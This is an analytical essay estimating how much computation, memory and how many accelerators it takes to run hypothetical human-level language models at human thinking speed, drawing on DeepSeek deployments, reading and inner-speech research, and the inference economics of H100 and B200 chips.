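The largest one for agents is attention. To write a new token, each layer compares the token's vector with a stored vector for every earlier token, and then adds up a second set of stored vectors in proportion to the results. Each of these steps takes one multiplication and one addition for every number in the vector. In the standard design:

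attention FLOP per new token = 4 × layers × vector length × tokens of context

(The formula in Kaplan and colleagues' paper has a 2 instead of a 4. That is right for the average token in a text, which has only half of the text before it.)

Suppose Model B has 60 layers and vectors of 7,000 numbers, roughly the shape of DeepSeek's largest models. With 100,000 tokens of context, attention takes 4 × 60 × 7,000 × 100,000, or 1.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. The weights take 10¹¹, so the total is 2.7 times what the simple rule gives. Attention and weights take equal computing power at about 60,000 tokens of context, and coding agents often work with much longer contexts.

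A standard dense transformer has about 12 × layers × (vector length)² parameters, so with 200 layers Model A's vectors would have about 200,000 numbers. Attention over 100,000 tokens would then add only 8 percent to the computation for the weights, because that computation grows with the square of the vector length, while attention grows only in proportion to it.

Newer designs avoid most of the extra computation. DeepSeek's V4 models merge the stored vectors of neighbouring tokens, and many of their layers then use only the merged entries that seem relevant. DeepSeek estimates that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much computation per token as the earlier V3.2, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters. For V4.1-Flash, increasing the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation per token by only a quarter. If Model B used the same design,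 the correction factor at 100,000 tokens would be at most about 1.25 instead of 2.7.

DeepSeek's comparisons also give less weight to low-precision operations. Chips can generally do twice as many operations per second when the numbers have half as many bits, so the company counts a 16-bit operation as 1, an 8-bit operation as 0.5 and a 4-bit operation as 0.25. The model still does the same number of operations, but they take less time. For the same reason, Epoch AI assumed in its estimate for OpenAI that newer chips run GPT-5 in 4-bit arithmetic and older ones in 8-bit.

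Storing weights in fewer bits doesn't always make the arithmetic faster. *DeepSeek-V4* describes experts with 4-bit weights that the chip multiplies by 8-bit inputs. On current hardware, the smaller weights take up less memory, but multiplying them is no faster than multiplying two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek thinks future chips could make this multiplication a third more efficient.

The rule also holds only if the computer uses each active parameter exactly once per token. A designer can instead send a token through the same layers several times, which lets the model do more computation per token without storing more weights. With k passes, each token takes 2 × k × active parameters FLOP. With four passes, Model B would need 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s instead of 10¹². The brain constantly sends signals round in loops, and Branwen thinks the near absence of loops is one way language models differ from brains.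 If human-level models turn out to need a lot of looping, they could require a large amount of computation even with a small number of parameters.

Reading can take less computation than the rule implies. In V4.1-Flash, most prompt tokens skip most of the computation in the upper half of the network, so only 8 billion parameters are active when it reads. This is useful for agents, which read far more than they write.

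### What would settle the question

A model of Model B's size that could do an entire professional job, including the parts a new employee has to learn, would show that a brain-sized model is unnecessary. Failures would be weaker evidence that a model must be that large, because even if every model with 50 billion active parameters fell short, the reason could be the training, the data or the lack of a design that nobody has thought of yet.

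It would help a lot if the companies with the best closed models published how many parameters those models use per token. If the strongest models used around 100 billion, there would be little reason to think the work they already do needs trillions. If they used several trillion, Model B would seem a much less likely candidate for human level.

A more informative experiment would vary total and active parameters separately, with the same training data, and test the models on tasks that current models fail. DeepSeek's comparisons can't separate the two effects because its models differ in several ways at once. If performance depended on total parameters, the sparse brain-sized model would be a better guide to the upper end than Model A. The experiment would also have to count tokens, because otherwise a small model that thinks for a very long time would appear to need less computing power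 than it does.

Branwen's hypothesis can also be tested with a reasonable amount of computing power. Branwen proposes training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, with a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls, and then testing them on arithmetic, small images and inputs designed to fool them. Training a 5-trillion-parameter model on 100 million words for a hundred passes would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, a fiftieth of what GPT-4's training used. Success would be strong evidence that size matters in the way Branwen thinks, but failure would be less conclusive because the effect might appear only at 100 trillion parameters.

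People would also have to agree on which human they mean. According to a rough forum estimate based on Go-playing programs, doubling a model's size is worth about one stone of handicap, and trained human players span about ten stones, from unusually weak to the very best. Ten doublings increase a model's size by a factor of about 1,000, which is about 90 percent of the gap between Model A and Model B on a logarithmic scale. If other work resembles Go, most of the disagreement could come from whether people mean a weak professional or the best one in the world.

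## How many tokens per second match human reading and thinking

Forecasters multiply a model's computation per token by a human rate, which ranges from 1.2 tokens per second, for typing, to 13.3, for Davidson's 10 words per second. The choice of rate changes the number of copies by a factor of 11. That is much smaller than the 2,000-fold gap between Model A and Model B, but the rates measure very different activities, and some are guesses.

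### Turning words into tokens

Psychologists count words per minute, while engineers count tokens per second. If a token is three quarters of a word, the conversion is:

- tokens per second = words per minute ÷ 60 ÷ 0.75 = words per minute ÷ 45

The figure of 0.75 words per token is an average for ordinary English. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list. Its designers usually build the list by starting with single characters and repeatedly joining the two pieces that most often appear next to each other in a large sample of text. Common words end up as one piece, while rare words and names break into several. If a technical text averages 0.6 words per token, someone reading it at 238 words per minute reads 6.6 tokens per second instead of 5.3.

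The differences between languages can be much larger. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it compared how many tokens its old and new tokenizers needed for the same greeting in 20 languages. The English version went from 27 tokens to 24, and the Gujarati version from 145 to 33. With the old tokenizer, a Gujarati speaker would have seemed to think more than five times as fast as an English speaker thinking the same thing. All the rates here are therefore for English.

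Code is hard to count in words because brackets, indentation and invented names all use tokens. A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum post by the AI researcher Ege Erdil, assumes about 10 tokens per line. At the reference rate, a model would write about one line per second.

### Typing, reading and speaking

The typing figure comes from an online test in which about 169,000 volunteers copied English sentences. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) analysed the test, and *The Typability Index*, a later paper that uses the same data, reports an average of 52 words per minute with a standard deviation of 20. Three quarters of the volunteers were between 11 and 30 years old, and people who visit a typing-test website may well type better than average. In a similar test on phones, 37,370 volunteers averaged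 36 words per minute (*How do people type on mobile devices*, 2019).

Typing researchers conventionally count every five characters as a word, which makes their words slightly shorter than real ones. At about four characters per token, 52 of these words per minute is 1.1 tokens per second instead of 1.2. More importantly, the volunteers were copying text and didn't have to think of anything to say, so the test measured their typing speed. Hardly anybody composes a report at 52 words per minute, which is more than 3,000 words an hour.

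The best source on reading speed is Marc Brysbaert's 2019 meta-analysis, which pooled 190 studies of adults reading English silently. The average was 238 words per minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction, which has shorter words. In the studies of reading aloud, the average was 183, which is a reasonable estimate for fluent speech.

In *Why We Need More Compute for Inference*, Andrew Ng, who has led AI teams at Google and Baidu, converts a reading speed of 250 words per minute to about 6 tokens per second. This is a useful target only for a chatbot, where generating text much faster has little value because people can't read it any faster. An agent, Ng points out, can easily generate hundreds of thousands of tokens before it shows anything to a person. Reading speed is also an odd measure of thinking, since a reader takes in sentences that somebody else has already composed.

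The remaining rates are forecasters' estimates. Aschenbrenner's 100 tokens per minute is 75 words per minute, less than half the speed at which people read aloud, so it is probably too low for anyone who talks to themselves all day. Davidson's 10 words per second is more than three times the speed of reading aloud.

| Activity | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing on a phone | 36 | 0.8 | 37,370 volunteers copying sentences |
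| Typing on a keyboard | 52 | 1.2 | Dhakal and colleagues, about 169,000 volunteers copying sentences |
| Inner monologue | 75 | 1.7 | Aschenbrenner's rough estimate |
| Reading aloud | 183 | 4.1 | Brysbaert's meta-analysis |
| Silent reading of non-fiction | 238 | 5.3 | Brysbaert's meta-analysis |
| Thinking | 380 | 8.4 | Figure used by Steinhardt and Epoch AI |
| Writing, speaking and thinking combined | 600 | 13.3 | Davidson's deliberately high estimate |

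The reference rate of 10 tokens per second, or 450 words per minute, is faster than every measured activity in the table.

### How fast people talk to themselves

Psychologists have tried to measure the speed of inner speech directly. In *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016) asked 20 adults to say the first thing that came to mind, either aloud or in their heads, and to time each sentence themselves. The silent sentences were slightly faster than the spoken ones. An earlier experiment at the same university had found no significant difference.

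People who speak quickly aloud also seem to speak quickly in their heads. *Dissociable pupil-linked arousal during overt and inner speech* describes three counting experiments in which people's counting speeds aloud and in their heads had correlations above 0.85. So somebody who silently pronounces whole sentences probably gets through about 4 or 5 tokens per second.

People may not do this most of the time, though. *Inner Speech*, a research review by Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), describes two forms. Expanded inner speech is like ordinary talking without the sound. In condensed inner speech, a person leaves out most of the grammar because they already know what they are talking about. The single word "interview" can stand for an appointment, the worry about it and the need to prepare. In Fernyhough's theory, people mostly use the condensed form and switch to the expanded one under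 stress or when the task is hard.

In *The ConDialInt Model*, Grandchamp, Rapin and colleagues (2019) explain the difference between expanded and condensed inner speech by how far the brain gets in preparing to speak. A speaker plans a meaning, puts it into words and then plans the movements of the mouth. In expanded inner speech, the brain does all of this and stops just before the mouth moves. In condensed inner speech, it stops earlier, sometimes before it has chosen any words.

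An experiment published in 1990 tried to measure how much people abbreviate their inner speech. Volunteers solved verbal problems silently while electrodes recorded their speech-muscle activity. They then reported the abbreviated inner speech they had used for each problem and expanded it into a full statement of their solution. To speak the full statements in the time they had taken to solve the problems, they would have had to talk at more than 4,000 words per minute, or about 89 tokens per second.

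The 1990 figure of 4,000 words per minute is the length of an explanation divided by the time it took to find the answer, not a speed at which anyone pronounces words, even silently. The volunteers gave their explanations afterwards, so they may have included steps they never took. A chess player who spots a good move in one second can use 100 words to explain it, which would count as 6,000 words per minute. Still, the 1990 figure may be a fairer comparison for a language model than the speed of inner speech, because a model that reasons in full sentences has to write out everything that a person skips.

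The experiment may also explain where the figure of 380 words per minute comes from. Epoch AI gives no measurement of its own, and Steinhardt had used the same number two years earlier. He guessed that people's mental fragments would be ten times longer as full sentences, which would bring the rate to 3,800 words per minute. That is close to the 1990 result, so both of his numbers may come from that experiment. If so, a widely used estimate of human thinking speed depends on a few volunteers' recollections of what they had just been thinking.

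### Ten bits per second

Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister calculated in December 2024 that people think at about 10 bits per second, while a typical Wi-Fi connection handles 50 million, according to the university's *Thinking Slowly*. They applied information theory to published data on activities such as reading, writing, playing video games and solving Rubik's Cubes.

A bit is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The paper, as quoted in IFLScience's *The speed of human thought*, gives the example of an advanced typist who writes 120 words per minute, or 10 keystrokes per second. If all the keys on a 50-key keyboard were equally likely, each keystroke would carry 5.6 bits, and the typist would produce 56 bits per second. But English is very predictable. After "th", the next letter is probably "e", so typing it adds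 little information. On average a keystroke carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

Zheng suspected that champion gamers would do better, but she got 10 bits per second for them too. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *The speed of human thought lags far behind your internet connection* explains that they move their fingers extremely fast but choose among fewer keys. The average typist, at 52 words per minute, would manage only about 4 bits per second.

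Some neuroscientists think the estimate of 10 bits per second leaves out most of what the brain does. Britton Sauerbrei, who wasn't involved in the research, objected that it ignores the signals people unconsciously use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble, and that including them would give a far higher rate. This is a good objection to using the estimate for the whole nervous system, but it matters less for a comparison with a language model, which doesn't control a body.

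The advanced typist writes about 2.7 tokens per second, so each token carries about 3.75 bits. A model that wrote equally predictable English at 10 tokens per second would produce 37.5 bits per second, nearly four times the human rate. That ratio only compares the model's writing speed with a good typist's.

Bits measure how hard an action is to predict, while FLOP measure the arithmetic used to produce it. A model reciting a national anthem produces almost no information, because anyone who knows the song can predict the next word, yet each token still takes the usual 2 operations per active parameter. The number of bits also depends on the predictor. A better model of English assigns the same text a higher probability, so the typist's measured bit rate would fall even if the typing stayed the same.

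The calculation also covers only what people do, which can be much less than what they think. A chess player who studies a position for 10 minutes and then picks one of 30 legal moves has produced about 5 bits, or 0.008 bits per second. A typist's output rate is about a thousand times higher, which clearly doesn't reflect a similar difference in thinking speed. For a forecaster, the useful part of Zheng and Meister's result is that people make deliberate choices slowly and mostly one at a time. The result doesn't measure how much computation each choice requires.

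### Does thought come in words?

All the rates in words per minute assume that people think in words, or at least that words are a good measure of how much they think. People are bad at telling how much of their own thinking is in words. In *Not everyone has an internal monologue*, a Popular Science reporter began to doubt whether they thought in full sentences within 10 minutes of calling Russell Hurlburt, a psychologist who has studied inner experience for 50 years.

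Hurlburt interrupts people with a beep at random moments, has them note what was in their mind just before it, and interviews them later. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough point out that the results sometimes contradict what people report in questionnaires, but that the long interviews may also change what people say they experienced. Studies of this kind suggest that adults use expanded inner speech only about 20 percent of the time. At the speed of reading aloud, that would be about 23,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, about a tenth of Epoch AI's 240,000.

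Some people report hardly any inner speech. Neuroscience News' *Inside the Quiet Mind* reports that adults with little inner speech had more trouble remembering words and judging rhymes than adults with a lot of it, but switched between tasks just as well. Measuring their thinking in inner words per minute would greatly underestimate how much they think.

Words also leave out whatever the brain does in parallel. A person recognises a friend across the street, or notices that a sentence sounds wrong, without any steps they could put into words. The same is partly true of a language model, since none of the arithmetic between one token and the next appears in the text. A token from Model A takes far more computation than a token from Model B, but the two look the same on the screen.

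The main difference from human thinking is that a language model does nearly the same amount of work for every token. It does about as much arithmetic for "the" as for the decisive step of a proof. A person can think silently for a minute and then write one sentence, but an ordinary language model can do more computation on a problem only by generating more tokens. A minute of silent thought would correspond to 600 tokens at the reference rate. A model's written reasoning therefore has to include some of what a person does without words, which is a good reason to expect it to need more tokens than the person has words in their head.

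### Is a faster writer a faster thinker?

Erdil's post argues against an older, cruder comparison between the clock speed of a graphics chip and the firing rate of synapses, because a chip can't do anything useful in a single tick. He estimated that a large language model of the time needed about 20 milliseconds per token, or 20 million ticks of a clock that ticks about a billion times per second. Synapses typically fire 1 to 100 times per second, and some people have concluded from the comparison that machines will think many orders of magnitude faster than brains. Erdil attributes a version of this argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI.

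This part of the post is fairly uncontroversial. Erdil also argues that tokens per second are a poor measure of thinking speed, because developers can trade quality for speed. A model with fewer layers generates tokens faster but writes worse text, and a program that picked tokens at random would be the fastest. GPT-3.5 generated tokens faster than GPT-4, but he thinks it's fair to say that GPT-4 thought faster on any difficult task.

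Erdil would rather compare total computation. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same computing power could generate 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second with a model that needs 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP per token. Such a model writing 50 tokens per second therefore uses far less computation than a person does, and Erdil concludes that the models of the time weren't thinking faster than people in any meaningful sense. One brain's worth of computing power would run Model B at 10,000 tokens per second and Model A at 5.

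His critics replied that speed should be measured by how fast a system solves a problem. One of them claimed that whenever AI has learned to do a task, it has done it far faster than people. Erdil called this a tautology, since people don't say AI can do a task until it beats the best humans at it. His counterexample was chess in 1997, when Deep Blue, the machine that matched the world champion Garry Kasparov, was a supercomputer. He argued that ordinary computers could have played at that level, but only with far more time per move than a human player gets.

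Another critic doubted the example because, at the time, strong players gained more from extra thinking time than programs did. The players looked hard at a few promising moves, while the programs searched huge numbers of bad ones. Erdil thought this missed his point, which was only that a slow program could match a human who had much less time. That seems right. A system can be as good as a person but slower, so the first human-level model may not be fast.

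The most useful suggestion in the debate was to compare speeds on the hardest tasks that both people and models can do, since speeds can't be compared on a problem the model can't solve. The commenter thought that, by this standard, the language models of the time were already 10 to 100 times faster than people. But if future models need extensive search to do hard research, they could be slower than people at research while staying much faster at easy work.

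Total computation is also a flawed measure of speed, because a wasteful program would count as a faster thinker than an efficient one that gave the same answer at the same moment. It doesn't distinguish one fast copy from many slow ones either.

The critics are therefore right about how to measure speed, and Erdil is right that a token rate doesn't measure it. One commenter calculated that 50 tokens per second is 18,000 lines of code per hour, easily 100 times what a programmer writes, but added that most of it would be boilerplate. If two models both run at 10 tokens per second, you can't tell which one thinks faster until you give them the same problem.

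### Which rate to use

The right rate depends on what the model has to match:

| What the model has to match | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| A person typing | 1 to 3 |
| A person talking, aloud or silently in full sentences | 4 to 5 |
| A person reading | 5 to 6 |
| A person's stream of thought | 4 to 90 |
| A day of a person's thinking, with the model running around the clock | 1.4 to 30 |
| The time a person takes to finish a job | 28 to 280 |

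The low end for the stream of thought assumes that people think in full sentences, and the high end is the 1990 estimate of the rate their condensed thoughts would reach if written out. The figures for the day of thinking spread the same two rates over 24 hours instead of eight. The last row gives the range implied by GPT-5's token use on METR's hour-long tasks.

Ten tokens per second is a reasonable choice for a single stream, since it is well above the speed of inner speech in full sentences and leaves some room for condensed thought. The high end of 90 is hard to rule out because it falls inside the range from METR's tasks, but this agreement is weak evidence, since the METR range spans a factor of ten and the 1990 figure came from a very different kind of task. At 90 tokens per second, Model B would need 9 × 10¹² FLOP/s and Model A 1.8 × 10¹⁶, nine times the reference figures.

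Better measurements of inner speech would improve the low estimate. Netsell and colleagues call for physical measures of speaking rate to check the times people record themselves, and researchers could also take such measurements while people do real work instead of saying whatever comes to mind. For the high estimate, the most useful experiment would be to give experts and models the same problems, ask the experts to write out every step of their reasoning, and compare the length of their writing with the number of tokens the models use. The experts would probably omit some steps and invent others, as the volunteers in 1990 may have done, but researchers could roughly check what they wrote by interrupting them at random moments while they worked.

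## How many accelerators a human-speed copy needs

Model A's weights would fill the memory of more than a thousand H100s, and Model B's would fill more than twelve. Both models therefore need far more H100s than their arithmetic alone would require. At an H100's peak speed of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, the arithmetic for 10 tokens per second would take one H100 for Model A and a two-thousandth of one for Model B.

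Memory mostly determines how many chips it takes to run even one copy. The same chips can then run many copies at once, and the number of chips each copy uses then depends on arithmetic, memory and software.

### Waiting for memory

For every forward pass, a chip has to fetch its weights from memory, multiply by them, and exchange results with the chips that hold the rest of the model. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, combines these jobs in one formula:

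- time per step = communication time + the longer of (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (FLOP ÷ peak FLOP/s)

A chip can fetch one block of weights while it multiplies by another, so only the slower job counts toward the total time. Erdil adds the communication time in full because a chip usually has to wait for the other chips' results before it can continue.

A dense model with 69 billion parameters just fits on one H100 at one byte per parameter. When the chip serves one user, it spends 0.07 milliseconds per token on arithmetic and 20.7 milliseconds reading the weights, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

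A second user in the batch doubles the arithmetic time but not the reading time. The two times become equal when:

- batch = (bytes per weight × peak FLOP/s) ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)
- batch = (1 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵) ÷ (2 × 3.35 × 10¹²) ≈ 295

On H100s, about 295 copies of a model can share its weights without slowing each other down, as long as their texts are short. Adding more copies makes all of them slower. The limit doesn't depend on the model's size, which cancels out of the calculation. It is also the same for 8-bit and 16-bit weights, because an H100 takes twice as long to fetch a 16-bit weight and twice as long to multiply by it.

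Using the doubled "sparse" speed from NVIDIA's datasheet would raise the batch to 591 and make any job limited by arithmetic speed seem to need half as many chips as it does. Real chips don't sustain even the ordinary peak. Erdil assumes they reach at most 70 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 75 percent of their peak bandwidth, which reduces the batch only slightly, to about 276.

### Why Model B needs batches of thousands

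Model B reads only 5 percent of its weights to write one token for one copy. But different tokens go to different experts, so this advantage disappears quickly as the batch grows. If the router picked a twentieth of the experts at random for each token, a batch of b tokens would use a fraction 1 − 0.95ᵇ of them, which is 64 percent for 20 tokens and over 99 percent for 100.

With a batch of 100 tokens, the chips read almost all of the trillion parameters, but each expert processes only about five tokens. For every expert to process 295 tokens, the batch has to be about 5,900 tokens, 20 times as large as for a dense model.

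The threshold can be higher still when the experts are small. *LatentMoE* (2026) calculates it for Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Alibaba, running on Nvidia's GB200 chips. To reach the threshold, the chip has to do at least 1,250 operations for each byte it moves. If it moved only weights, 625 tokens per expert would be enough. But it also has to move the experts' inputs and outputs, which are large relative to the weights of such small experts, so the threshold rises to 1,418 tokens. Services that need to respond quickly usually give each expert only a few hundred tokens.

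### The KV cache

Copies can share weights, but each has its own text and therefore its own KV cache. For every token of context, the cache holds two vectors per layer, called a key and a value. Attention splits its work among parallel parts called heads, and several heads can share one key and value, so the usual formula is:

- bytes of cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens of context

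*How fast can an LLM go?* applies this to a version of Meta's Llama 3 with about 70 billion parameters. It has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, so every token of context takes 164 kilobytes of memory at 8 bits per number. A text of 1,536 tokens takes 252 megabytes, and 64 such texts take 16 gigabytes. A single text of 100,000 tokens also takes about 16 gigabytes.

Batching doesn't reduce the time it takes to read each copy's cache, because every cache is different. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) finds that a larger batch increases the arithmetic per byte in the feed-forward blocks but not in attention. For the Llama model on an H100, once a text is longer than about 1,400 tokens, reading its cache takes longer than multiplying by all the weights. Beyond that length, no batch is large enough to keep the arithmetic units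 busy.

*WaveFront Decoding* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for two much smaller models, with 2.6 and 3.5 billion parameters. The limit for these models is only about 200 tokens of context. The figure of 295 copies is therefore right for reading weights but too high for whole systems with long texts.

Designers can shrink the cache a lot. Suppose again that Model B has 60 layers and vectors of 7,000 numbers. With the original transformer design, it would store a full-length key and value in each layer, or 840 kilobytes per token. At 100,000 tokens, one copy's cache would take 84 gigabytes, more than an H100 can hold.

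DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model with 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, instead stores one compressed vector of about 512 numbers per layer. With the same method, Model B would need 31 kilobytes per token, or 3.1 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. But Erdil calculates that the method makes DeepSeek-V3's attention take four times as much arithmetic. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes the design as a deliberate attempt to fit the model to the hardware.

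Agents' texts can be even longer. *InferenceX Articles*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a benchmark that replays real coding sessions, with a median input of 140,000 tokens. At that length, a copy of Model B would need 4.3 gigabytes of cache, even with compression.

### Model A: 1,250 chips for the first copy

At one byte per parameter, Model A's weights take 100 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights fill 1,250 H100s, leaving no room for a cache.

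Each of these chips takes 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's paper, gives the same figure for an H100. Model A is dense, so the chips have to read their whole memory for every token. This limits the model to about 42 tokens per second, even when the chips run only one copy.

If Model A has 200 layers and the chips are in servers of eight, Erdil's formulas give about 40 milliseconds of delay per token from communication between chips. Reading from memory at a realistic bandwidth takes another 32 milliseconds, so one copy could run at about 14 tokens per second, which is not much faster than human speed requires.

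Running one copy at 10 tokens per second would use only 0.08 percent of the chips' peak arithmetic. At 30 percent utilisation, the same chips have enough arithmetic for many more copies:

- useful FLOP/s = 1,250 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 = 7.4 × 10¹⁷
- copies = 7.4 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 370
- H100s per copy = 1,250 ÷ 370 ≈ 3.4

However, the 370 copies also need memory for their caches. With vectors of 200,000 numbers, the original transformer design would store 80 megabytes per token. If compression saved as much as it does for Model B, that would fall to 2.9 megabytes. An 8,000-token text would then take 23 gigabytes, and 370 such texts would need about 110 more H100s. The chips would also have to exchange more data than they do for one copy, so with all 370 running, each copy might run at less than 10 tokens per second.

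At 100,000 tokens, each copy's cache would take about 290 gigabytes, the memory of 3.7 H100s, which is slightly more H100s than its share of the arithmetic requires. One argument on AI forums assumes a larger amount of data for each copy of a brain-sized model, about 1 percent of the size of its weights. For Model A that is a terabyte, so a million copies would need more than 12 million H100s just to hold their data.

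### Model B: plenty of arithmetic and nowhere to put the text

Model B's weights take up one terabyte of memory, which fits on 13 H100s. At 30 percent utilisation, each copy needs only 0.0017 of an H100's arithmetic, so the 13 chips could do the arithmetic for about 7,700 copies. But the weights leave only 40 gigabytes of memory free, or 5 megabytes for each of the 7,700 copies. That is enough for about 170 tokens, or one long paragraph.

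Bandwidth isn't the problem at this speed. At 10 tokens per second, each step can take 100 milliseconds, and an H100 can read everything in its memory in 24. What limits the number of copies is how much the memory can hold. Servers normally have eight chips, so two of them are a more realistic minimum than 13 chips. The table shows how many copies of Model B would fit in two servers and in sixteen, with compressed caches:

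| Context per copy | Copies on 16 H100s | H100s per copy | Copies on 128 H100s | H100s per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 1,100 | 0.014 | 38,000 | 0.0034 |
| 100,000 tokens | 91 | 0.18 | 3,000 | 0.043 |

Memory limits all four results, even after allowing for the extra arithmetic that compressed attention needs. With 100,000 tokens of context, a copy takes up at least 25 times as much hardware as its arithmetic for the weights would require.

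The larger installation is much more efficient because it still needs only one set of weights, so with 8 times as many chips as the smaller one, it has 33 times as much room for caches. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) notes the same effect in real systems, where each server handles more work as the model spreads over more servers.

### Who needs which number

The size of the smallest installation that can run a model limits who can run it. This number matters for a small company that wants to run one copy privately, or for somebody who has stolen the weights. Either would need 1,250 H100s to run Model A, but only two ordinary servers to run Model B.

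The share per copy is for estimating how large an AI workforce a given stock of chips could support, or what an hour of its work costs a company with plenty of demand. Using the smallest installation instead would greatly underestimate the workforce. For Model B, dividing a million H100s by 13 gives 77,000 copies, but the same chips could hold more than 20 million, even with 100,000 tokens of context each.

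Using the share for a single user would be just as wrong. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) points out that running a leading mixture-of-experts model means buying several data-centre chips just to get enough memory, even for one user. Most of the chips' arithmetic capacity then goes unused.

A single user might do better with cheaper machines that have a lot of memory but little processing power. Nvidia's RTX Spark, a 2026 chip for laptops and small desktops, has 128 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of roughly 300 gigabytes per second. With 4-bit weights, Model B takes 500 gigabytes, so about five of these machines could hold it. One copy needs only 25 gigabytes of those weights for each token. Even if the machines worked one after another, reading those 25 gigabytes would take 83 milliseconds, which allows up to 12 tokens per second. Communication and other delays could bring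 this below 10, but the estimate suggests that running something like Model B at human speed doesn't necessarily need a data centre.

### What real systems achieve

The best check on these estimates comes from DeepSeek-V3, which has about three quarters as many active parameters as Model B. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test in which the SGLang team ran the model on 72 H100s using SGLang, an open program for running language models. Each chip handled 256 sequences with 2,000 tokens of context each. Each eight-chip server generated 22,282 tokens per second, or about 10.9 per second for each sequence. That is almost exactly the reference rate, so each H100 was running 256 human-speed copies, which is 0.004 of a chip per copy.

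The implied utilisation is:

- 22,282 × 2 × 37 billion ÷ (8 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 10 percent

At peak speed, the arithmetic for the weights would have taken about 10 milliseconds of each 92-millisecond step, and reading a chip's entire memory would have taken at most 24 milliseconds. Much of the remaining time probably went on attention, communication and waiting for the busiest chips. A mixture of experts often sends too many tokens to a few popular experts, leaving other chips waiting. In a separate comparison, placing copies of the popular experts on several chips made the model write 2.5 times as fast. Splitting each batch in two, so that one half could compute while the other communicated, increased speed by about a quarter.

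DeepSeek's own service did somewhat worse, according to figures that LMSYS quotes. It ran on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed. Each server of eight H800s generated about 14,800 tokens per second with an average context of 4,989 tokens, which is 7 percent utilisation by the same formula. Including attention roughly doubles that figure, because at that context length DeepSeek-V3's compressed attention takes about as much arithmetic as its weights.

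Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives figures for DeepSeek's whole service, including the servers that read prompts. It reports that the service generated 168 billion tokens in 24 hours, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user. DeepSeek used an average of about 227 servers that day, so each chip served an average of around 51 users at once, or 107 if each had received only 10 tokens per second. A human-speed copy therefore used about 0.009 of an H800, counting prompt reading and quiet hours. Model B would need about 0.013 because it has more active parameters.

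Peak FLOP/s is a poor guide to how fast a chip can run these models, as a weaker chip shows. The H20, another chip for the Chinese market, has 15 percent of the H800's peak at 8 bits, but its memory is slightly larger and faster. *Together with SGLang* (LMSYS, 2025) reports that a server of eight H20s wrote 5,700 tokens per second after inputs of 4,096 tokens. It was running DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of the same size and design as DeepSeek-V3. That speed is 39 percent of what DeepSeek got from its H800s, and 18 percent utilisation. The H20 would have done far worse if arithmetic had been the limit.

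Memory can make an even bigger difference when a model only just fails to fit. SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark called InferenceX, formerly InferenceMAX. When each user gets 50 tokens per second, SemiAnalysis's *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 74 tokens per second per H100, and *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 per H200. These counts appear to include the tokens the model reads.

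The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. DeepSeek-R1's 671 gigabytes of weights fit on eight H200s but not on eight H100s, so running it on H100s means splitting it across servers that have to communicate. The best H100 result also used different software, so memory may not explain all of the 13-fold gap. When users can accept slower output, the gap shrinks to about twofold, with peaks of 1,376 tokens per second on the H100 and 2,965 on the H200. Those peaks imply utilisation of about 5 and 11 percent.

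Software can change the results very quickly. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a 100-fold improvement in 26 days for a model with nearly the same number of active parameters as Model B. A slow result from a model's first week is therefore very poor evidence of how many copies the hardware can eventually run.

These measurements fit Epoch AI's assumption of 5 to 30 percent utilisation, but most are in the lower half of that range. At 10 percent, the arithmetic share is about 0.005 of an H100 for Model B and 10 H100s for Model A, three times the estimates at 30 percent. Model A might exceed 10 percent, because a dense model has no delays from overloaded experts and needs a much smaller batch. But nobody has tried to run a model of its size, and communication among more than a thousand chips could easily cancel that advantage.

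### The same count on a B200

Nvidia's B200 is the successor to the H100 and H200. With 8-bit weights and 30 percent utilisation, the counts become:

| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB | 180 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Peak FLOP/s at 8 bits, without sparsity | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Batch at which a dense model stops waiting for its weights | 295 | 281 |
| Chips to hold Model A's weights | 1,250 | 556 |
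| Chips per copy of Model A, by arithmetic | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Chips to hold Model B's weights | 13 | 6 |
| Chips per copy of Model B, by arithmetic | 0.0017 | 0.0007 |

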